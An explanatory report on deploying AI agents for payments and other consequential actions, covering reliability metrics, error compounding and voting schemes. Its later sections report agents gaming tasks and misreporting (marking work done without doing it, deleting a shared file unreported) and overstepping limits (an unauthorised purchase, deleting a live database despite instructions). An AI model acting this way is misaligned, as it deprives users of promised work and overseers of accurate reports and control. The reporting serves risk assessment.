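# Configuring and supervising AI agents for financial transactions and other consequential actions

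## What makes an agent's action consequential, and what can be configured?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that read or change outside systems. For example, an agent can pay an invoice, not just answer questions about it as a chatbot would. Many of the things agents do are harmless and easy to undo. An action is consequential if a mistake in it would cause serious loss or harm, or if it is hard or expensive to undo. Examples include releasing a payment, placing a trade and renewing a prescription. The firm that deploys an agent decides how carefully the agent works before taking such an action, and most precautions add expense or delay.

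### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It can act because of the software around it, called the harness. The harness gives the model a list of tools, such as one that looks up a supplier and one that creates a payment. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and fills in its inputs, such as a supplier number and an amount. The harness runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model selects its next step. This loop continues until the model determines that the goal has been reached or the harness stops it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) similarly describes agentic systems as splitting a goal into sub-tasks, calling tools, observing the results and revising their approach.

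The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, mentions several ways tool calls can fail: an agent may call a tool that does not exist, call the wrong tool, or give the right tool the wrong input. A call to a missing tool produces an error message, but a payment tool given a valid account number for the wrong company will pay that company.

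A long agent task differs from a single chatbot answer mainly because the output of each step becomes the input of the next, often with nobody reading it in between, whereas a person usually reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little stock. The authority that a firm gives the agent matters as much as the model does. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) compares a credit agent that summarises an applicant's file with the same agent when it has the power to refuse the loan. The model may be identical, but in the first case a human reviewer still makes the decision.

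### A month-end invoice run

Take a company whose agent pays 400 supplier invoices at the end of each month. The agent makes about five checks on each one:

- Does the bank account match the supplier's record?
- Does the amount agree with the order and the delivery?
- Has the company already paid this invoice?
- Did the invoice really come from the supplier?
- Has the right manager approved it?

That makes 2,000 checks in a run. An error rate of one in a thousand, which would hardly bother a chatbot user, means two wrong checks every month.

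The agent may pay the wrong payee, because two suppliers have similar names or because someone has altered the bank details on file. It may pay the wrong amount, for example by missing the decimal point in 1,250.00 and paying 125,000. It may pay a bill twice when the supplier sends a second copy under a new reference. Or it may pay a forged invoice for goods that nobody ordered.

Forgery and a wrong payee often go together, since a fraudster can write in a known supplier's name and announce a new bank account. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has warned that AI lets criminals impersonate others and take over accounts quickly and at scale, as PYMNTS's *OCC Flags Extra Payment Checks as AI Aids Impersonators* (2026) reported. When a supplier's account changes, one of the sending bank's two checks before it releases the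 money concerns the name on the new account.

These errors can cost very different amounts even when the invoices are for the same amount. A supplier that is paid twice usually wants to keep its customer and can credit the surplus against the next bill. A fraudster will probably have moved the money elsewhere. The net loss is the amount not recovered plus the cost of correcting the error.

Coupa, which sells purchasing software, already runs an agent of roughly this kind. In its first five weeks in production, the agent prepared 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, which reported on the company's August 2026 release. That averages about $8,400 a payment, so a run of 400 invoices at the same average would move roughly $3.4 million. One customer said the agent cost about $27 in AI credits and saved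 an estimated $2,000 of staff time in a single week. These figures come from Coupa and its customer, and they don't measure accuracy. The agent does not release the money itself, because a person or a separate system has to approve that step.

### Criticality and reversibility

Criticality is how much harm an error in a task or step would do. It depends on the size of the loss, how reversible the action is, and who bears the consequences.

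Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo an action, and it can change over time. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the organisation. A change also becomes harder to reverse once it leads to obligations such as a contract or a sale. In the invoice run, a wrong entry in tomorrow's payment batch takes a few seconds to correct today, but after the batch has gone out, the company has to ask for its money back.

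A small error can be serious if it affects many people. A misread amount on one invoice affects one supplier, but a mistaken rule about foreign account numbers could misdirect every foreign payment in the run, and the unpaid suppliers may need that money to pay their own staff.

Criticality depends on how much harm an error would do, not how likely the error is. IMDA also separates likelihood from harm. It counts the task's complexity and the agent's autonomy among the factors that make an error more likely, and reversibility and the field's tolerance of error among those that affect how harmful it is. A more accurate agent makes the invoice run safer, but releasing a payment is just as critical as before, because a wrong payment does the same damage however rare wrong payments are.

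### Twelve classes of action

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for the kinds of action that financial agents take. The scale has twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, but the paper is a working draft and the scale is not yet an industry standard. The table gives each class's reversibility grade and an example from the invoice run.

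| Class | Kind of action | Example in the invoice run | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve | Open an invoice and the supplier's record | Not applicable |
| A2 | Analyse or compute | Compare the invoice with the order | Not applicable |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Write a query for a clerk to send | Full |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Suggest holding an invoice | Full |
| A5 | Write to internal records | Add a note or update a supplier's details | Reversible |
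| A6 | Submit or commit internally | Close an invoice as checked | Partial |
| A7 | Communicate externally | Email the supplier | Hard to reverse |
| A8 | Transact within bounds | Place a temporary hold on a payment | Partial |
| A9 | Move funds | Release the payment | Irreversible |
| A10 | File with a regulator | Submit a tax return | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | Alter who may approve payments | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |
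| A12 | Delegate or create agents | Give a second agent payment credentials | Adds to other risks |

On this scale, a fully autonomous agent that can only read poses less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. This comparison is useful because people often judge an agent by its independence alone. But Hsu and colleagues note that access to sensitive data can make even a read-only agent much riskier.

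An action's class isn't enough to determine how critical it is. Payments of $40 and $4 million both belong to A9, so Hsu and colleagues also record other features, including the impact on customers and markets and the range of people affected.

Updating a supplier's bank details is an internal write, which the table classes as reversible, but it is reversible only until the next payment run. If the new details are wrong, payments to that supplier then go to the wrong account. A firm that grades each step by itself would miss this, so it also has to consider how later steps will use the result. The same applies when several agents share the work. One may retrieve the data, another build the transaction and a third submit it, so together they can move money although none of them could do so alone.

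### What a deployer can set

A configuration is everything a deployer can set about an agent: the model, its reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the checks, the permissions and the human approval. Two firms can buy the same product and face very different risks. Hsu and colleagues contrast an agent that has read-only credentials in a test environment with the same product that has credentials for live systems. How a firm arranges several agents also matters. Han notes that a new arrangement can change the financial action even when the model stays the same.

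| Setting | Choice in the invoice run | Running cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A small, cheap model or a stronger one | Stronger models usually cost more per call | Varies by model |
| Reasoning effort | How much working the model produces before it acts | Rises with the amount of working | Rises too |
| Number of attempts | Match each invoice once, or three times and compare | About three times as much for three attempts | Small if the attempts run side by side |
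| Checkers | A fixed rule compares account numbers, or a second model rereads the invoice | Very little for a rule, another model call for a model | Very little for a rule, longer for a model |
| Tool permissions | The agent can read supplier records but cannot edit them | Very little | None, unless it needs a tool it lacks |
| Spending limits | No single payment above $10,000 | Very little | None below the limit |
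| Human approval | A clerk approves every payment, every batch or only unusual items | Staff time | From minutes to days |

A stronger model, more reasoning, repeated attempts and extra checkers are meant to make errors rarer, and the firm pays for them on every run. Permissions and spending limits restrict what an error can do without making errors rarer. For example, an agent that misreads a letter cannot redirect next month's payments by changing supplier records if it lacks permission to edit them. These restrictions also make the agent less useful, because it must hand over any job that needs a missing permission or exceeds the limit. A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect, and escalation means handing the step to a person or a stronger check.

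Human approval is usually the slowest setting, but it need not apply to every action. In IMDA's guidance, the strictest option is for a person to review everything the agent does. The agent can instead ask for approval only at significant steps such as making a payment, or only for payments above a set amount. In the least strict option, it never asks, though people may audit its work afterwards. If a clerk needed one minute per item, reviewing all 2,000 checks in the invoice run would take more than 33 hours, and reviewing only the 400 payments would take nearly seven. Reviewing only exceptions could be much faster. PYMNTS expects people to end up handling exceptions such as a supplier that suddenly changes its bank account, an unusually large invoice, or a payee the firm has never paid before.

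### What agents do in finance now

Surveys consistently find that agents are common in finance, though their estimates vary. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of the financial firms it surveyed were at least piloting agents, with 29% in pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. Adoption was higher among financial technology firms (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Fintech News.

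A later survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reported in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), gives a higher figure. Of the firms that responded, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. Some of the gap between 52% and 80% may be real growth, but the samples also differ, and only about 100 British firms completed the whole questionnaire, reporting on themselves. The 2% is probably more informative here, because a firm can count as a user of agents without letting one do anything irreversible.

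Firms show the same restraint in trading. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that autonomous trading remains limited even though most British financial firms use AI of some kind. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year, and 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself. One worry is that one firm's mistake could harm others. In a Wharton School simulation, trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by reacting to one another.

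In payments, agents prepare transactions for people to release. According to Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, BNY, a large American bank, has nearly 140 "digital employees", each made up of several agents and supervised by a person. The first one for payments has a narrow job. It reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment, works out which country a place name such as "York" refers to, validates the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Validations that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. Microsoft supplies BNY with software, so it has an interest in reporting good results, and fewer open investigations do not by themselves show that the corrections were right.

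At BNY, a manager likewise reviews an agent's draft reply to a client before it goes out, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026). OpenAI (2025) reports that 20,000 of the bank's employees, many of them outside specialist teams, were building agents by December 2025. Hsu and colleagues report that agents at the Singaporean bank DBS draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. Each week, engineers at the payments company Stripe merge more than 1,300 agent-written code changes after human review.

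Some financial systems act without asking a person first. Card-fraud systems approve or decline a purchase within milliseconds, too fast for human review, under rules that people set in advance. However, these systems make a narrow decision, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance notes that fraud scoring is a common use of older statistical models trained on past transactions.

Banks are stricter with agents that belong to somebody else. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said that outside agents could not move customers' money, although authorised connections could still read balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's agent, Muse, dozens of times a week. The bans are only partly about safety. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*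 (Albu, 2026) reports that banks have also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which banks have their own reasons to dislike. The bans are therefore weak evidence about how often agents make mistakes. Bank of America says it will keep its limits while it works out who is liable for a payment that an AI authorised, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

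## How reliable are agents on long tasks?

Most financial firms do not let an agent release money by itself. How useful that caution is depends partly on how often agents complete long tasks correctly. Even an agent with a low error rate at each step can be unreliable on a long task, because it has many chances to make a mistake.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake at one step has no effect on the others. The probability of getting n steps right in a row is then p^n. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting each step right has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake.

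| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 14% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 82% |

The month-end invoice run has 2,000 checks, so an agent that gets 99.9% of checks right would complete only about one run in seven without a mistake. For 99% of runs to be free of mistakes, the agent could make only about one mistake in 200,000 checks. That many checks would take the company more than eight years of monthly runs, so it could hardly confirm such a low error rate from its own experience.

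The same arithmetic applies to a popular measure of progress, the length of task that agents can complete half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, tracks this measure and defines length as the time a skilled person would need. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) cites METR's finding that this length keeps doubling. A 50% success rate is useful for comparing models but far too low for releasing payments. If errors occur at a constant rate, an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would reach 90% only on tasks of about an hour and a half, and 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes.

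### Where the simple formula goes wrong

Agents can recover from some mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the agent or a later check repairs a share r of the mistakes before they do damage, the chance that a step fails permanently is (1 − p) × (1 − r). With 99.9% success per step and nine in ten mistakes repaired, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Recovery is easiest when the mistake produces an error message. A payment to the wrong company produces a confirmation instead, so nothing prompts the agent to look again.

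Mistakes also cluster, which can make the formula too optimistic or too pessimistic. The invoice agent makes two wrong checks a month on average. If both always concern one supplier whose name resembles another's, every run contains mistakes, but a clerk who reads that supplier's invoices will find them. Or the agent might make 24 mistakes in the month a large supplier changes its invoice format and none in the rest of the year. The average is still two a month, but eleven of the twelve runs contain no mistakes.

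One mistake can also make the next more likely, because the agent keeps reading its own earlier output. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 invented facts during long conversations and stuck to them when users corrected it. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. How quickly errors accumulate over hours or days of work is still an open question, according to the same Princeton study.

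### What a 90% success rate can hide

Most benchmarks report the average share of tasks an agent completes, but two agents with the same average can differ greatly in how consistently they complete the same task. The metric pass^k measures this consistency as the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k repeated runs. By contrast, pass@k is the share on which it succeeds at least once in k runs, so it rewards occasional success.

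Suppose agent A always fails on the same tenth of its tasks and always succeeds on the rest. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every task, independently each time.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^5 (succeeds all five times) | 90% | 59% |
| pass@5 (succeeds at least once) | 90% | 99.999% |

Each agent can be expected to get 40 invoices wrong in a single run of 400. If agent A's 40 are the invoices in foreign currencies, the company can give those to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest. Agent B's errors could be on any of the invoices, and will be on different ones next month. Repeating the work and comparing the answers would expose many of agent B's errors but not agent A's, because agent A would give the same wrong answers again.

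Inconsistency can be a problem even when each answer looks reasonable by itself. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts and refuses it in the other two. Customers in the same position would then get different treatment, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

### How the Princeton study measured reliability

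Rabanser and colleagues borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They divided reliability into four dimensions and measured them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
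| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use similar kinds of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and tool use vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How well accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How well accuracy holds up when data formats or tool names change |
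| Robustness | Prompt | How well accuracy holds up when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success gets a higher confidence rating than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close the confidence ratings come to the actual results |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
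| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

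Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off random word choice, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. They also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail and changed the format of data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model, GPT-4o, checked the records of the agents' work for broken rules.

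The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a high average.

### Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose steadily. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public scoreboard, accuracy across two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's narrower range of possible actions may make it easier for agents to behave consistently.

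The scoring explains part of the narrow range. If an agent succeeds on a share s of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2s − 1)². Over five attempts, all successes or all failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. An agent that always fails a task therefore counts as perfectly consistent on it. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 is more than four times as accurate. A firm should look at accuracy as well as reliability, since an agent that consistently fails can have a high reliability score.

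Even so, the consistency results show that one successful trial is not enough reason to put an agent to work. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. Costs also varied a lot between attempts at the same task, especially on GAIA.

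Reliability also depends heavily on the type of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, so a firm learns little about its own invoice run from a reliability score on a different kind of task.

### Reworded instructions and broken tools

Many agents got different results when a request was reworded, though rewording should make no difference. The tracker's prompt scores range from 0.76 to 0.96, and an agent scoring 0.76 keeps roughly three quarters of its original accuracy when a task is reworded. The rewordings imitated real users' typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They had little effect on most of the leading models on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

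A company that tests its agent with only one neatly written instruction will miss this weakness. It should test the different ways its staff may phrase the same request, such as "pay everything due by Friday" and "clear this week's invoices."

Agents seemed to cope much better with broken tools and changed data formats, on which most scored close to 1. The test of broken tools was fairly mild, though. It disrupted 20% of tool calls, but the published procedure retries each one up to three times before passing the failure to the agent. The stated probabilities imply that agents have to handle a failure in only about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their format changes cover only a few of the changes agents meet in real use.

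### Agents often cannot tell when they are wrong

An agent that could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong could hand them to a person. This requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, as well as calibration. If an agent gets 90% of invoices right and states 90% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help a clerk find the errors.

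Calibration has improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has improved less evenly, rising on τ-bench but stagnating or falling on GAIA. On Princeton's scoreboard, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and random ratings would score 0.5. The most accurate agent, with 80.0% accuracy, is tied for the lowest discrimination.

The detailed results for τ-bench are worse than the general trend suggests. Every agent was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed modest improvement. Setting aside the tasks on which agents were least confident usually raised accuracy on the rest no more than setting aside tasks at random would have. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. If the invoice agent behaved like most of the others, a rule that sent its low-confidence payments to a clerk would catch wrong payments little better than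 picking payments at random.

Rabanser and colleagues got these confidence ratings by asking the agent directly, because most customers have no access to a model's internal workings. They note that a separate model or a specially trained predictor could also estimate confidence, at extra cost.

### Wrong charges and refunds

The safety tests on τ-bench required an agent to verify the customer's identity, make only authorised changes, get the amounts right and refuse to make exceptions to the airline's policies. Every model's most common violation was getting an amount wrong, for example by refunding more than the customer had paid, applying a credit of the wrong value or charging the wrong price.

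The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. But GPT-4o judged the results, and it can make mistakes. The finding still applies directly to payments, because an agent can follow the right procedure with the right customer and move the wrong amount.

A correct result on τ-bench does not prove that the agent acted safely. The benchmark counts a task as successful if the airline's records end up as they should. An agent could skip the identity check, change the right booking for the real customer and still pass. If the customer were an impostor, the same shortcut would give away someone else's booking.

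### What the study leaves open

The study's two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are a small sample. Each attempt had a time limit of five minutes on τ-bench and ten on GAIA, so the study did not test anything as long as a month-end invoice run. Airline refunds resemble bank customer service in some ways, but neither benchmark includes bookkeeping or a batch of supplier payments. Coupa's and BNY's own figures don't measure accuracy, so they can't show how reliable agents are at this work.

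The results may also depend on the software that ran the agents, because the researchers used only one harness for each benchmark. They also corrected two problems in their earlier work. Their first formula for outcome consistency scored every task on which the five attempts disagreed at all as zero, which made agents look less consistent than they were. Some agents had also been able to find the answers to GAIA's questions in a file on the test computer or on websites.

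A broader objection is that agents will become reliable as models become more capable, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but argue that current agents are far from perfect. More accurate agents do leave less room for inconsistency. With an average success rate of 80%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%, while at 99% the range is only 95% to 99%. But even at 99%, the average doesn't show whether the remaining failures are misfiled notes or misdirected payments.

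Newer models may already have narrowed the gap, but in late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 models, the latest from May, and none from OpenAI's GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4 families. Among the additions from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, which does not suggest that the problem was disappearing by itself.

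### Agents that cheat

An agent can also fail by taking a forbidden shortcut and presenting the work as finished, which researchers call reward hacking. In the invoice run, an agent whose job is to clear a list of unmatched invoices might mark them all as matched without matching them. This is harder to notice than an ordinary mistake because the list looks the same as it would if the agent had done the work.

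The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times and counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary. The table gives the share of runs in which selected models cheated.

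| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models that anyone can download cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Small differences in the ranking mean little, since Claude Opus 5.5's plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so switching to another model from the same developer can greatly change a firm's risk.

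These rates don't directly predict how often an agent will make a wrong payment, because an invoice run may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. The company says it funds its public tests itself, although it also sells private tests to AI developers. The model that cheats least is not necessarily the best at everything else. Google's newest models, for example, were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, which is useful for an agent that opens invoices from strangers.

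In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

### Purchases and deletions without authority

Agents have done similar things outside tests. In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, had spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as an unauthorised purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation. The loss was small, but an agent that can skip confirmation for a small purchase might also skip it for a larger one.

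In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite explicit instructions not to. It did so during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. Replit's chief executive apologised.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests of compliance, harm severity and responses to reworded instructions could have revealed these weaknesses before release. That is plausible, but they argued it afterwards and did not test the two products this way. Withholding permission to delete the database would have protected it more reliably.

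Neither case shows how common such incidents are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, 622 of which involve destructive actions. It rates 121 of the 3,607 reports as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible, while about four in five describe minor damage or none. The reports are unverified accounts from users, and a language model sorted them into categories. People are also more likely to post about a failure than about a task that went well, so the collection gives examples of what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

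## What do slower and more expensive configurations buy?

A firm that finds its agent too unreliable can pay for more work on each task. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Way of spending more | Added cost | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | More text per call and a longer wait | Slips in calculation, overlooked conditions | Errors caused by false or missing information |
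| Repeated attempts with a vote | One more call per attempt | Mistakes that vary between attempts | Mistakes that most attempts repeat |
| A separate checker | At least one more call, plus redoing rejected work | Mistakes the checker can recognise | Mistakes whose cause also misleads the checker |
| Several agents dividing the work | Notes passed between agents | Mistakes caused by too much accumulated text | Mistakes caused by a poor division or a poor note |

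### Longer reasoning

Providers charge for a model's reasoning by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, so longer reasoning costs more. It helps when the model has all the facts but needs several steps to reach the answer, such as checking whether three partial deliveries add up to the quantity on an invoice. But it cannot supply a missing fact. If a fraudster has altered a supplier's bank details in the company's records, an agent that only compares the invoice with those records will approve the wrong account however long it reasons.

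Extra reasoning can even worsen results on long tasks. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an agent should stop and write a plan, running the model Llama-3.3-70B 100 times at each setting in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft.

| When the agent planned | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
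| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step took 69 times as many tokens as never planning, and the score hardly changed. A second test suggests this is because each new plan could cancel the previous one before the agent had carried it out. In that test, the agent had to find its way through a network while seeing only the nearby connections, and it was most likely to return to a place it had just left when it planned at every step.

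Gemini 2.5 Flash also did markedly worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it mixed up the markers for plans with those for its own reasoning. Asking a model to plan only when necessary did not work reliably, because it tended to plan always or never. Training a model to choose when to plan worked better. A much smaller model that Paglieri and colleagues trained this way scored 0.387 with only 1,714 tokens.

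These results come from games, and newer models may handle frequent planning better. Still, the highest effort setting may not be the safest. A firm can test several settings on past invoices to see where accuracy stops rising.

### Repeated attempts and a vote

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two attempts at the same check can give different answers. If the mistakes vary and the right answer comes up most often, a vote among several attempts will usually find it. The simplest method is to make a fixed number of attempts and take the majority answer. It is more efficient to repeat the check until one answer leads by k votes, because easy checks then finish quickly and disputed ones get more attempts.

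The chance that this rule selects the right answer can be calculated from a puzzle called the gambler's ruin. Two gamblers start with k coins each, and the loser of each round gives the winner one coin until one of them has none left. Here one gambler represents the right answer, the other represents a single wrong answer, and each round is a vote. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others.

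Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it must contain w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The wrong answer wins this mirror sequence, which has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is more likely than the second by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has one mirror image, so the same factor gives the overall odds of the right answer winning. Converted from odds to a probability, this is:

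1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is right with probability p, it adds 2p − 1 to the right answer's lead on average. Reaching a lead of k therefore takes about k/(2p − 1) votes when the right answer nearly always wins.

The formula assumes that all wrong votes go to the same answer. This is the worst case, because scattered wrong answers would split the vote. The formula also shows when voting does harm. If an invoice's layout is so confusing that the agent reads it correctly only 40% of the time, requiring a four-vote lead lowers the chance of a right answer to about 16%.

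### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses this voting rule, and tests it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier researchers had found that leading models could usually manage five or six disks but almost never more.

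MAKER made a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning, for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It had to return the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call. From trial runs, Meyerson and colleagues calculated that a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run.

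The model got roughly one answer in 1,000 wrong, so a single attempt at each move would have produced about a thousand mistakes. With voting, the system made every move correctly. Stronger reasoning models would have cost more even if they never made a mistake, because their price per token is higher.

The system also discarded answers that ran past 750 tokens or came in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around one time in ten, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. These errors also tended to occur on the same moves. If all errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole run. The researchers found many more such moves when they counted the long and badly formatted answers than when they discarded them.

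One move needed 18 votes. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in several attempts the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk. The right answer eventually won, but voting is bad at correcting a misreading that recurs across attempts.

The method depended on small steps because two attempts at a long series of steps would rarely agree on all of them, and the cost of voting until one answer led would rise exponentially with the number of steps per call. An agent that gets 98% of invoice checks right would get 100 in a row right only 13% of the time, so a company should apply voting to each check rather than to a finished batch.

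The puzzle is much better defined than office work. The researchers supplied the strategy, each move had one right answer, and every call received a complete description of the position. An invoice agent, by contrast, may lack a delivery note or have to decide whether a letter is forged. The experiment shows that voting can remove occasional slips from a very long task, but it did not test whether voting can settle a question when the evidence is inconclusive.

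### Voting on 2,000 invoice checks

Suppose a cheap model gets 98% of the month's 2,000 invoice checks right, and the company wants a 99.9% chance of a run with no mistakes. The table applies the formula to this case. Its last column also assumes that each check has a 0.1% chance of being one that every attempt misreads.

| Required lead (k) | Calls per check | Chance of a perfect run | The same, with shared misreadings |
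|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.1 | 43% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 98.3% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 4.2 | 99.97% | 13.5% |

If mistakes are independent, requiring a lead of four votes meets the target with about 4.2 calls per check, or about 8,300 calls in total instead of 2,000. A simple majority of five attempts would use more calls and give only an 86% chance of a perfect run, because a three-to-two vote is enough to decide a check. The attempts can run in parallel, so most checks need not take much longer than before.

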